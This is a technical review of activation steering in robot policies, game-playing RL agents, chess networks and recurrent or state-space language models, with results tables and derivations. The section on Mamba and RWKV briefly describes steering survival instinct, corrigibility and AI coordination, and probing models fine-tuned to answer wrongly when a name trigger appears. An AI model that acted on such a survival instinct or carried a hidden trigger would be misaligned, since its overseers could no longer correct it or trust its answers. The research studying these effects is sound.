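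Miao and colleagues fitted the matrices on 15 runs per task and tested them on 30 others. The table gives success rates when the same matrix is used for all denoising steps. Diffusion Policy is a robot controller without a vision-language model.

| Policy and benchmark | No steering | Mean difference | SAE features | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 43% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 62% | 71% | 76% | 84% |
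| π0.5, MetaWorld | 69% | 79% | 77% | 94% |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld | 71% | 71% | 79% | 82% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32% | 36% | 42% | 45% |

A separate matrix for each denoising step did about equally well, with its largest advantage on LIBERO with π0.5 (80%). On a real arm, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of about 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials per task. Fine-tuning on successful runs lowered the success rate in five of six simulated comparisons, but the fine-tuning used very few examples and only 200 training steps.

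The RoboCasa results are the most informative. COAST added 13 to 16 points there, even though the policies were fully trained and the kitchen changed in every run. Fully trained policies rarely fail on LIBERO and MetaWorld, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in training on those benchmarks, and steering may partly have made up for the missing training.

The comparison with other methods probably favours COAST, because it was tried with up to 240 combinations of settings per task, against four strengths for the mean-difference vector. Miao and colleagues say they chose the settings on the fitting runs, but several of their detailed tables give the best result of a sweep.

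COAST was also compared with random matrices that shrink activations by the same amounts but in random directions. These lowered average success by two percentage points on RoboCasa and three on 26 MetaWorld tasks, so the choice of directions matters overall. But on the ten MetaWorld tasks with individually reported results, random matrices raised average success from 36% to 61%, compared with 79% for COAST and 50% for mean-difference vectors. A large gain on a few difficult tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right directions.

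Matrices fitted to one task often helped with another, especially when the two tasks' failures had similar activations. However, some of the reported gains are impossible given the baselines in the main results, such as a 67-point gain on a task that already had an 80% success rate.

Contrasting whole runs may also partly capture the results of success rather than its causes, because a successful run includes images of the drawer already open. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) explains COAST's failure in a small gridworld this way.

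### Reaching the action expert

The weak results for mean-difference vectors on RoboCasa agree with *DiMaS* (2026), which reports that linear steering methods from language and vision-language models fall short in an action expert that generates continuous movements.

Replacing an action expert's activations can nevertheless make a robot perform a different task from the one requested. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded π0.5's activations during one task, then inserted them into two late expert layers while the model faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the model's actions matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one. On a real arm, the replay produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random activation changes of the same size did so in 1 of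 48 trials.

When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. These activations evidently encode places in the workspace more than objects. A vector taken from the expert could therefore encode "move to where the cup was" and fail in a new layout. COAST's gains in kitchens that change suggest that some useful directions are not tied to a place.

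The vision-language part has more influence over which task the robot attempts. Editing it at the positions of the instruction's words made four of five models choose the right goal without any instruction. But the models often ignore language when the scene makes the task obvious. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs, even though a linear probe could distinguish the types of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Steering a word-like direction may likewise have little effect if the model isn't using the instruction.

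*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) steers the expert directly by adding a fixed vector for each future action in the chunk, repeated at every denoising step. Such steering can make a rare movement more likely, but it cannot produce a movement that has zero probability under the policy. This limit may explain why the "high" and "fast" neurons had so little effect, if the arm was already near the top of the range it had learned.

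Steering also works better when the robot's choices are closer to language. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) applies a mean-difference vector to the first output token of a navigation model. With real robots, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, but an operator switched on the vector only after a failure. The higher figure therefore includes second attempts, some of which might have succeeded without the vector.

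### Sparse autoencoder features in robot policies

SAE features beat mean-difference vectors in six of the seven comparisons in the COAST results, the reverse of their ranking on AxBench. But the SAE method in those comparisons was itself a mean difference, computed over features after removing rare and uninformative ones, and its steering strength was chosen from a wider range. The results therefore don't show that single features steer robots well.

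Grant et al. report that Swann et al. used SAE features in π0.5 to influence which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction. They also report that Khan et al. steered a robot's gripper with an SAE trained on text, which is vector transfer from language to movement.

Grant and colleagues found that an SAE can score well on reconstructing activations and still make a robot policy fail. When they replaced π0.5's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the policy succeeded in 81% of runs if the SAE processed each action token separately, but in only 3% if it used their average. The averaged version explained more than 95% of the variance but lost the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Averaging made no difference in another model, SmolVLA. Feature clamping avoids most of this damage because it adds the reconstruction error back in.

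Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model. But at most depths in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals cut success by 50 points or more. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) also finds features that respond only to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of a movement. Such features may be of little use for steering other runs, even if they explain one run very well.

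## Game-playing policies without memory

The robot controllers inherited directions for words from a language model. A network trained only to play a game has no such directions and accepts no prompts, so a steering vector must come from what the network observes or does. Many of these networks are also feed-forward, meaning they compute each move from the current observation alone. A vector made by subtracting activations can steer such a network when the contrast is visible in the observation, as with a maze that does or doesn't contain a reward, but fails when the contrast is only in which action the network takes.

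### The cheese and the top-right corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning to move a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. The network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. At each step it takes in a 64 × 64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put.

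During training, the cheese always lay within the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese can lie anywhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at what they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

A regression on three distances predicted which way the mouse went with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, although the mouse has to go around walls.

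### Eleven channels and one edited activation

About halfway through the network, the activations consist of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels that each form a 16 × 16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values followed it.

To test whether the channels affect behaviour by conveying the cheese's position, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with those recorded in another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly convey the cheese's position, but they also convey other information. In a smaller test on 30 mazes, replacing eleven randomly chosen channels had about the same effect whether or not the cheese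 was in the same place in both mazes.

Editing a single number was enough to redirect the agent. Mini and colleagues set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 alone. The mouse often walked towards the part of the maze that corresponds to the edited position, even when the real cheese was elsewhere. They measured this with a normalised path probability. If the direct path to a square takes $n$ steps, with action $a_i$ at position $s_i$, the measure is the geometric mean of the action probabilities:

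$$P=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave the mouse a 0.647 probability per step of following the direct route, averaged over all target squares, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. These probabilities multiply along the path, so the chance of completing a ten-step route without a pause or a wrong turn is 1.3% with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. A mouse that pauses or turns back can still arrive, so these figures understate how often it reaches the target.

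Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest targets, and the mouse often went towards the corner instead.

### Steering vectors from two forward passes

Editing channels by hand requires finding them first. A steering vector doesn't. To compute the cheese vector, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the activations:

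$$v_{\mathrm{cheese}}=A(m,c,s_0)-A(m,\varnothing,s_0).$$

Here $m$ is the maze layout, $c$ the cheese's position and $s_0$ the mouse's starting square. The resulting vector has 32,768 entries. Like the earliest steering vectors for language models, it comes from a single contrasting pair.

Subtracting the cheese vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision squares of 100 mazes. At the starting square, this effect is guaranteed because the subtraction gives exactly the activations for the maze without cheese. The same vector also worked at other squares, even though the mouse's movement had changed the input image.

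The experimenter computes the top-right vector by subtracting the network's activations on a maze from its activations on a copy with an extra path leading further up into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. Turner, a co-author of the maze paper, found that in one maze a strength of 0.5 had a minor effect, a strength of 1 had a large effect, and a strength of 20 made the mouse's movements senseless.

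Neither vector worked in reverse. Adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't keep it away from the corner. A likely reason for the cheese result is that the network already has a clear signal of the cheese's position, so strengthening it changes little. By contrast, the smile direction at the bottleneck of a U-Net worked both ways.

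The procedure itself transferred well between networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 agents, each with the cheese placed in a different region of the maze. Turner reports that subtracting a cheese vector worked in every agent that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the evidence consists of example mazes and one case was ambiguous. Adding the vector to one of these agents did increase cheese-seeking in the maze shown.

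### Why a vector on a map encodes a place

A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two tiles of its position in the first maze. Mini and colleagues base this limit on examples and don't count how often it holds. The walls seem to matter much less, since a vector from one maze also worked in a differently shaped maze with the cheese in the same spot.

The limit follows from how a convolutional network arranges its activations. Convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so moving the cheese moves the pattern it produces but leaves the pattern's shape roughly unchanged. Let $b_k(x)$ be the pattern that cheese adds to channel $k$ at displacement $x$ from the cheese. A vector computed with cheese at position $p$ then has the entries $b_k(x-p)$. Subtracting it in a maze with cheese at $q$ leaves

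$$b_k(x-q)-b_k(x-p).$$

If $p=q$, the two patterns cancel. If the positions are far apart, the pattern of the real cheese remains, and the subtraction only lowers activations where there was no cheese. The next block sets negative values to zero before its first convolution, which may be why subtracting in the wrong place has so little effect. The tolerance of two tiles also makes sense, because a 25 × 25 maze maps onto a 16 × 16 grid, so two tiles are about 1.3 grid cells and the patterns still overlap.

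The vector therefore encodes "cheese at this position" rather than cheese in general. A steering vector for a text transformer has one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, and the experimenter can add it at any token. The nearest equivalent on a map is adding the same number at every position of a channel. This removes the dependence on position but also makes it impossible to send the mouse to a particular square.

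The top-right vector often works in other mazes because large mazes have their top-right corners in nearly the same part of the picture. When Turner applied the vector from a small maze to a larger one, it drew the mouse to the centre. Small mazes fill only part of the picture and are surrounded by padding, so the corner of a small maze can coincide with the middle of a large one. The vector still directed the mouse to the same position in the picture, even though the corner was now elsewhere. Similarly, replaying activations in π0.5 sent a robot arm to where an object used to be.

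### A choice that the activations do not show

Poupart and colleagues tested steering on a preference between two equally good routes, which, unlike the cheese, is not visible in the picture. They used a gridworld small enough to check every step. The start is in the middle of the left side and the goal is opposite it. One route goes over the top and the other along the bottom, and each takes four moves. The policy is a small MLP trained only to reach the goal.

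The researchers recorded runs of the unsteered policy. For methods that need contrasting examples, they treated activations from successful runs along the requested route as positive and those from the other route as negative. K-Steer, one of these methods, trains a classifier on activations and uses its gradient to change them. COAST is the filtering method that had improved robot success rates.

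| Method | Top route taken when steering to the top | Bottom route taken when steering to the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43% | 57% |
| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Mean-difference vector | 41% | 52% |
| COAST | 49% | 51% |
| K-Steer | 45% | 56% |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

COAST produced nearly the same even split whichever route the researchers requested, so it blurred the policy's preference without controlling it.

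The mean difference fails because of what the network has observed when it makes the choice. At the start, a run that will go over the top and a run that will go along the bottom have the same observation. A feed-forward network therefore computes the same activation $h$ for both, and the difference at the fork is

$$h^{+}-h^{-}=h-h=0.$$

Averaging over all the steps of each run gives a non-zero vector, but only because the average includes the later squares, where the runs have already separated. That vector represents being on the top route, which is a consequence of the choice.

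Steering toward the top route could even make the policy less likely to take it. After the first move up, the rest of the route is right, right, down. The unsteered policy moves right with a probability of about 90% at the first two squares and down with 93% at the last, so activations typical of this route lead to moving right or down. Adding their average at the start might encourage a move down, which begins the bottom route. The measured probabilities did fall slightly in both directions, but by less than the variation between repeated experiments.

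### Building the vector from policy gradients

Policy Gradient Steering (PGS) replaces the average activation with the effect of the activation on the action:

$$v_{\mathrm{PGS}}=\mathbb E\big[\rho_t\,\big(G_t-b(o_t)\big)\,\nabla_h\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\big].$$

The gradient at the end is the direction to change $h$ to make action $a_t$ more likely after observation $o_t$. $G_t$ is the total reward from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted. Here it is positive for the top route and negative for the bottom one. The baseline $b(o_t)$ reduces noise. The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for runs recorded with a different policy and equals 1 otherwise. The average is one fixed vector, which the experimenter adds to $h$ as in ordinary activation addition.

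Suppose the network chooses only between up, with probability 0.43, and down, with probability 0.57, at the fork. The gradient with respect to each action's score is $1 - p$ for the action taken and $-p$ for the other, where $p$ is that action's probability. A run that goes up earns a reward of +1 and contributes (0.57, −0.57). A run that goes down earns −1 and contributes −(−0.43, 0.43) = (0.43, −0.43). Their average is (0.50, −0.50), which raises the score for up and lowers the one for down, even though both runs started from the same activation. Backpropagation then converts this change in scores into a change in $h$.

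By the same arithmetic, the gradient for an action's score is only 0.07 where the policy already takes that action 93% of the time. Most of the vector therefore comes from the fork, where the policy splits its probability between actions, rather than from the rest of the route. In a further test with one demonstration per route, PGS still reached 82% and 83%.

PGS is therefore similar to fine-tuning. It is one step of RL that changes only the vector, and it needs a reward and a backward pass through the network. The vectors that Meral and colleagues fitted to image generators also outperformed averages, because the fitting accounted for the vectors' effect on the output. In the gridworld, however, the average at the moment of decision contains no information.

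To compare methods fairly, Poupart and colleagues often gave each the same budget $\varepsilon$ for changing the action probabilities, measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a small change, the strength that uses up the budget is

$$\alpha=\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}},$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how quickly the probabilities change as the activation moves. With a budget of 0.1, PGS raised the top route to 80% using 32 numbers, and fine-tuning raised it to 83% by changing 484.

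### How text avoids the problem

The zero-difference argument also applies to language models, but the usual procedure avoids a zero difference by putting the behaviour into the input. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of prompts that asked the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answers. One prompt contained the letter for the desired behaviour, and the other contained the letter for the opposite behaviour. The paper recorded the activations at that letter. One step earlier, where the two prompts are still identical, the difference would have been exactly zero, as at the fork in the gridworld.

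Language models take their own output as input, so an experimenter can write a choice into the text and record its effect on the activations. By contrast, a feed-forward policy gets information about its action only through the action's effects on the next observation.

A chess model that reads a game as text has an advantage over a policy without memory, because the moves already played contain clues to the players' skill. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained transformers on 16 million human games written as lists of moves. He computed one skill vector as the difference between the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and derived a second from a linear probe.

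Adding a skill vector to the larger model raised its win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish only slightly in normal games, from 69.6% to 72.3%, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. A random opening resembles beginners' play, so the model may estimate that the players are weak and predict more weak moves. The vector would then correct that estimate.

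Steering still depends on location in a text model when the concept is itself a location. Karvonen also used a separate probe vector for each kind of piece on each square. Subtracting the vector for a piece, such as a pawn on c2, raised the share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. But the edit also made the model's representation of nearby pawns less distinct.

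### Chess networks that take in the board

Poupart and colleagues next steered Maia-1500, a convolutional network trained to predict the moves of players rated about 1500. They computed separate vectors for forks, pins and skewers, each from 40 puzzles. The reward was 1 for the correct move and 0 for any other.

| Method | Gain from one adaptation | Gain with all three active | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
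| PGS | 0.403 | 0.804 | 1,152 |
| LoRA | 0.378 | 0.803 | 46,080 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.382 | 0.807 | 663,552 |

The gains are increases in the average log-probability of the correct move, so a gain of 0.403 makes that move about 1.5 times as likely and a gain of 0.804 makes it about 2.2 times as likely. They measure a preference for the right tactic in puzzles, not overall playing strength.

In every combination, each tactic gained at least 1.53 times as much as it did from its own vector alone. The vectors therefore combine well, but this also suggests they aren't very specific. Each vector had a KL budget of 0.1. Under the quadratic approximation behind the strength formula, three vectors would together produce a divergence of about 0.3 if their effects were unrelated and about 0.9 if they were identical. The measured value was 0.69, so the vectors probably share much of their effect, perhaps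 a general shift towards tactical moves.

PGS was also tested with vectors that vary by square. The main version adds the same number at all 64 squares of a channel. A version with a separate number for each square produced only about half the gain, 0.208. A fork can occur anywhere on the board, so a square-specific vector fits the training puzzles better than new ones. Estimating 64 times as many numbers from 40 puzzles also adds noise, and the comparison doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

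The vectors worked much better early in the network. Steering only the first of the six residual blocks gave a gain of 0.417, and steering only the last gave 0.152. A vector adds the same values to every square, and these don't identify which piece to move, so later layers probably need to combine them with the position.

Other chess experiments have used concepts that are visible on the board, an advantage they share with the cheese vector. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) steered Maia-2, a transformer that takes the player's rating as an additional input, in *Playing Dumb*. They chose positions where the model blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. Amplifying SAE features for relevant concepts, such as a threat to a piece, raised the model's accuracy in the lowest rating band from 14.4% to 42.7%, while random features raised it to only 16.3%.

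Retraining the output layer brought accuracy to 82.8%. Changing the rating input is even simpler, and at ratings of 1800 to 1999 the unsteered model found the best move in 89.4% of these positions. That comparison is partly circular because of how the researchers chose the positions, but it shows that steering was a weak substitute for the rating input the model already had.

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, has no such setting. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found puzzles that its middle layers solve but its final output gets wrong, usually because later layers favour a quieter move over a sacrifice. They used gradients to build a vector that counteracts this preference and added it at all 64 squares, which recovered the solution in 71.7% of these puzzles.

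*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a similar effect in AlphaZero, where moving activations towards a concept's vector could improve play on puzzles that require the concept. Vectors that detected their concept more accurately in test positions also improved play more. On AxBench and in image generators, by contrast, how well a vector detected its concept was a poor predictor of how well it steered.

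### Passing and pressing in simulated football

Football is harder because the effect of one action depends on teammates and opponents. Poupart and colleagues used four trained team policies in Google Research Football, a simulator. One policy, group_pressure, wins the ball back often but rarely passes. A PGS vector trained with a reward for completed passes raised the policy's average from 6.0 to 29.8 completed passes per match. LoRA reached 32.0 with the same KL budget, while a random vector (5.6) and fine-tuning (4.8) had no clear effect.

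The steering vector raised attempted passes from 12.8 to 64.0, while the share completed stayed at about 47%. The number of completed passes varied a lot between matches, with a standard deviation of 16. Vectors computed from matches against one opponent also increased passing against the others.

The method was much less reliable across other teams and goals. Poupart and colleagues tried to increase completed passes, regained possession and shots in all four teams, using data from each team's own matches. Only five of the twelve averages moved in the intended direction. In one team, average completed passes fell from 70.2 to 28.2. Regained possession was especially difficult to increase, and it fell slightly in three of the four teams. A regain can result from several players closing down space together, and a reward for the whole team doesn't show which player's action deserves the credit.

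## Recurrent language models and recurrent policies

A recurrent network carries a memory, its recurrent state, from one time step to the next. Each output depends on both this state and the current input, so an experimenter can add a steering vector either to a layer's activations or to the state. An edit to the activations works much as it does in a transformer, while an edit to the state carries over to later steps. Both kinds of edit have worked, in language models and in an agent that plays a puzzle game. Edits to the state are less predictable because they can fade, build up or disappear when the network revises its memory.

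Recurrent language models were among the first that researchers steered. *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) looked for vectors that would make an already trained recurrent model reproduce a chosen sentence. A sentence corresponds to a series of states, and changing one word can change every later state, so the paper sought a single vector for each sentence. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) looks back on this work and its extension to the transformer GPT-2, where "steering vector" had the narrower meaning of a vector that makes the model generate one exact text. Subtracting the average of these vectors for negative texts from the average for positive texts gave a vector for positive sentiment.

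### How long an edit to the state lasts

In the simplest recurrent memory, the state $s$ keeps a fixed share $a$ of its value at each step and adds the new input:

$$s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + x_t.$$

If the experimenter adds a vector $u$ once, $a^k u$ remains after $k$ steps. With $a=0.9$, one added unit has shrunk to about 0.12 after 20 steps. If the experimenter adds one unit at every step instead, the total is

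$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots \;\to\; \frac{1}{1-0.9} = 10,$$

and it has already reached 8.8 after 20 additions.

Twenty tokens is roughly one sentence, so a vector added once before an answer would be nearly gone by the second sentence. Adding the same vector at every token would eventually make the shift ten times as strong as intended. Holding the shift at one unit would require adding one unit at the start and 0.1 at every later step. The right amount depends heavily on how much of the state is retained at each step. With $a=0.99$, 82% of a single edit survives 20 steps, and repeated one-unit additions build up towards 100 units.

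Real networks have many retention factors, and in newer designs these change with the input. Mamba belongs to the family of state-space models, which update a state $h$ and compute an output $y$ from it:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

In Mamba, a quantity $\Delta$, computed from the current token, controls how much of the old state is kept. If $\Delta$ is ten times its usual value at some token, a retention factor of 0.9 becomes $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, so a single token can erase most of an earlier edit to the state.

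*State-offset Tuning* (2025) describes this fading as a practical problem for a fine-tuning method that trains only the starting state of a state-space model. The change is multiplied by $A_t$ at every step, so its effect varies and tends to shrink. The paper's own method adds a constant $h'$ only when the model reads the state:

$$y_t = C_t\,(h_t + h').$$

The offset never enters the recurrence, so it neither fades nor builds up. Training sets the value of $h'$, so this is light fine-tuning, but an experimenter could add a mean-difference vector at the same point. A simpler version adds the constant to $y_t$ instead, which is ordinary activation addition.

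Older recurrent networks can limit the build-up in another way. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) accumulates information in a cell state $c$ and passes it through tanh, which never exceeds 1. An entry of 10 in the cell state has hardly more effect on the output than an entry of 2 (for which tanh is 0.96). The larger entry does take longer to fade, however.

A transformer stores keys and values for every earlier token instead of a single state. An edit that changes them persists, but it affects later tokens only to the extent that they attend to the edited tokens. In a recurrent network, the activations help compute the next state, so editing them also changes later states and has a lasting effect.

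### Mamba and RWKV against matched transformers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) made the first direct comparison in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, studying Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design for language models. Both have a residual stream, so contrastive activation addition needed no changes. They compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They also compared a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model with the Llama 2 chat model of the same size, a looser match because the training data differed.

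The examples were the paired multiple-choice questions that Panickssery and colleagues had used on Llama 2. They cover seven behaviours: coordination with other AI systems, willingness to accept correction, hallucination, preference for immediate rewards, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. Paulo and colleagues computed one mean-difference vector from the activations and another from the recurrent state, and added them at strengths between −3 and 3.

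Activation vectors worked best in the middle layers of all four models. The largest effect in Mamba was a 15-percentage-point change in the probability of answers showing a survival instinct, and the largest in BTLM was a 20-point change for hallucination. Several behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, hardly changed in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but the direction of its response was consistent across layers and as the steering strength increased, whereas Llama 2's response sometimes reversed.

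These results show that the method transfers, but they are weak evidence that recurrent models are harder to steer. Paulo and colleagues did not scale the vectors to a common length, because vectors of equal length have different effects in different models. A strength of 1 can therefore be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. They also reported the layer with the largest effect at each strength, which makes every model look more steerable than it would with a layer fixed in advance.

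Directions were at least as easy to read in Mamba as in BTLM. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned both models to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then trained probes on activations from easy questions without that name and tested whether the probes could recover the correct answers to hard questions with it. A mean-difference probe scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

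Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer. State vectors alone did change behaviour. Adding both the activation and state vectors usually changed it slightly more than adding one, but always by less than the sum of their separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, adding the state vector slightly weakened the response. Their explanation is that the activation vector already alters the state, so the state vector partly repeats the same edit.

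A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, which is too short to show whether an edit lasts, so the researchers also asked RWKV for a story about dogs. They added a state vector only once, at the last token before the reply. A vector computed from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" produced a story in French at a strength of 0.5. A vector for hate instead of love produced a gloomy story about unfriendly dogs. When the edit was too strong, the model no longer wrote the story. A vector for the style of a text message produced a cheerful message about new earphones at strength 1 and only "U ok?" at strength 2.

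These examples show a lasting effect on the text, but not necessarily on the state. Once the model has written a few words of French, those words become input and make more French likely, even if the original edit has faded. Separating the two causes would require tracking the state vector's size through the reply, or replacing the first French words with English ones.

### Newer state-space models and hybrids

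More recently, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used steering to improve Mamba's general performance instead of adding a concept. They looked for a layer where varied information passes through a small set of parameters, and identified layer 20 in Mamba-130M, a very small model. They multiplied 668 of that layer's 768 components by 2 or 5, using 5 for the components whose removal harmed predictions most.

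This kind of edit improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. The researchers tuned the settings once for each model on general text, not separately for each task. Mamba-130M's score rose from 84% to 92% on a test of finding one fact hidden in a long text.

The edit amplifies 87% of the components, so it mostly increases one layer's contribution relative to the rest of the network. Amplifying what a layer already computes does not require pushing each activation in a particular direction, which may explain why multiplication worked here even though it failed to add a concept when Staniszewski and colleagues applied AUSteer literally to a music generator.

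When Mohan and colleagues disrupted the components of Mamba related to factual knowledge, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose for all nine kinds of fact they tested and nearly tripled on average. In a transformer, a similar edit lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. They conclude that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping subspaces. If so, a strong steering vector might disturb more unrelated knowledge in Mamba than in a transformer. The multiple-choice tests on Mamba and RWKV could not have detected such damage.

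Hybrid models alternate recurrent layers with attention layers. Paulo and colleagues excluded one such model, StripedHyena, because its attention layers put it outside their definition of a recurrent network. Activation addition should apply directly to hybrids, since they also have a residual stream, but how well they respond to a concept vector is an open question. The effect of an edit to the recurrent state might also last longer than in Mamba, because even after the edit fades from the state, attention layers could still read the keys and values of tokens processed while it was strong.

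### A plan stored in an agent's memory

The most detailed evidence on editing a recurrent state comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent agent for the game in 2019. It runs its stack of three convolutional LSTM layers three times before each move. Each layer has a cell state and a hidden state, each laid out like the board with 32 numbers per square.

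Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict an agent's future moves from its cell state. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often very early in the game. Bush and colleagues call these routes the agent's plan.

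To change the plan, they added the probe's vector $w_k$ for class $k$, such as "up" or "never", to the cell state at one square:

$$g_{x,y}\leftarrow g_{x,y}+w_k.$$

The vector has only 32 entries and works at any square the experimenter chooses, whereas the maze solver's cheese vector covered the whole map and was tied to one position. The probes are also trained on examples from many boards and squares, so they avoid the zero difference that made mean-difference vectors fail at the fork in the gridworld.

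Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without steering, the agent took the short route. They added "never" along the short route at every step, and a direction at the start of the long route until the agent followed it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

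| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors had about the same length as the probe vectors, and their success varied widely. Some probably drove the agent off the short route, which left only the long one. Comparing the probe vectors with the random ones is therefore important. The box edits in layer 1, for example, look moderately successful on their own but beat the random vectors by only 25 points.

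Bush and colleagues found that edits failed more often when they were too weak or too strong. Editing more squares along the long route helped at low strengths but hurt at high ones. Leaving out the "never" edits reduced success much more for the agent's path than for the box's.

### Harder levels and single channels

Those levels offered a simple choice between two routes. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried to redirect a separately trained agent of the same design on difficult standard levels and report that plain addition was not precise enough there. They instead made the smallest edit that would raise the probe's reading for the new direction to a target, as in the probe-based method for robot controllers, and set its readings for the other directions to zero.

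Changing a box's planned direction redirected the box in 49.3% of cases on average. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when it later had to come away from it. The rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without such an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own planned direction did much worse, at 7.1% and 20.7% on the same two measures.

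Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a simpler way to edit the same agent's plan in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state and found that many each represent movement in one direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Editing these channels by hand redirected box movements in 86.3% of cases and the agent's own movements in 53.2%.

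The improvement over the probe's 82.5% is within the margin of error for boxes but large for the agent's own movements. The researchers attribute this to the probe also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, so that its vector changes activations that have no influence on the move. The same happened with vectors in image and music generators that detected a concept better than they produced it.

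The effect of an edit also depends on which part of an LSTM's state it changes. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of each step reduced this agent's performance by 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left it unable to solve any level. Bush and colleagues nevertheless succeeded by editing their agent's cell state. Each layer computes its hidden state from its cell state, so editing the cell state can also change the hidden state.

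### Thinking steps and edits that do not last

The agent solves more levels if it has to stand still at the beginning. During these thinking steps, it receives the same picture repeatedly while its state continues to change. Six thinking steps raise its success rate by 4.7%, and the probes show the plan becoming longer and more accurate over these steps.

The agent also gains time to plan on its own, by walking in a circle without touching a box. In the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of these circles begin within the first five moves, when the plan is worse than usual. Forcing the agent to take six thinking steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early circles.

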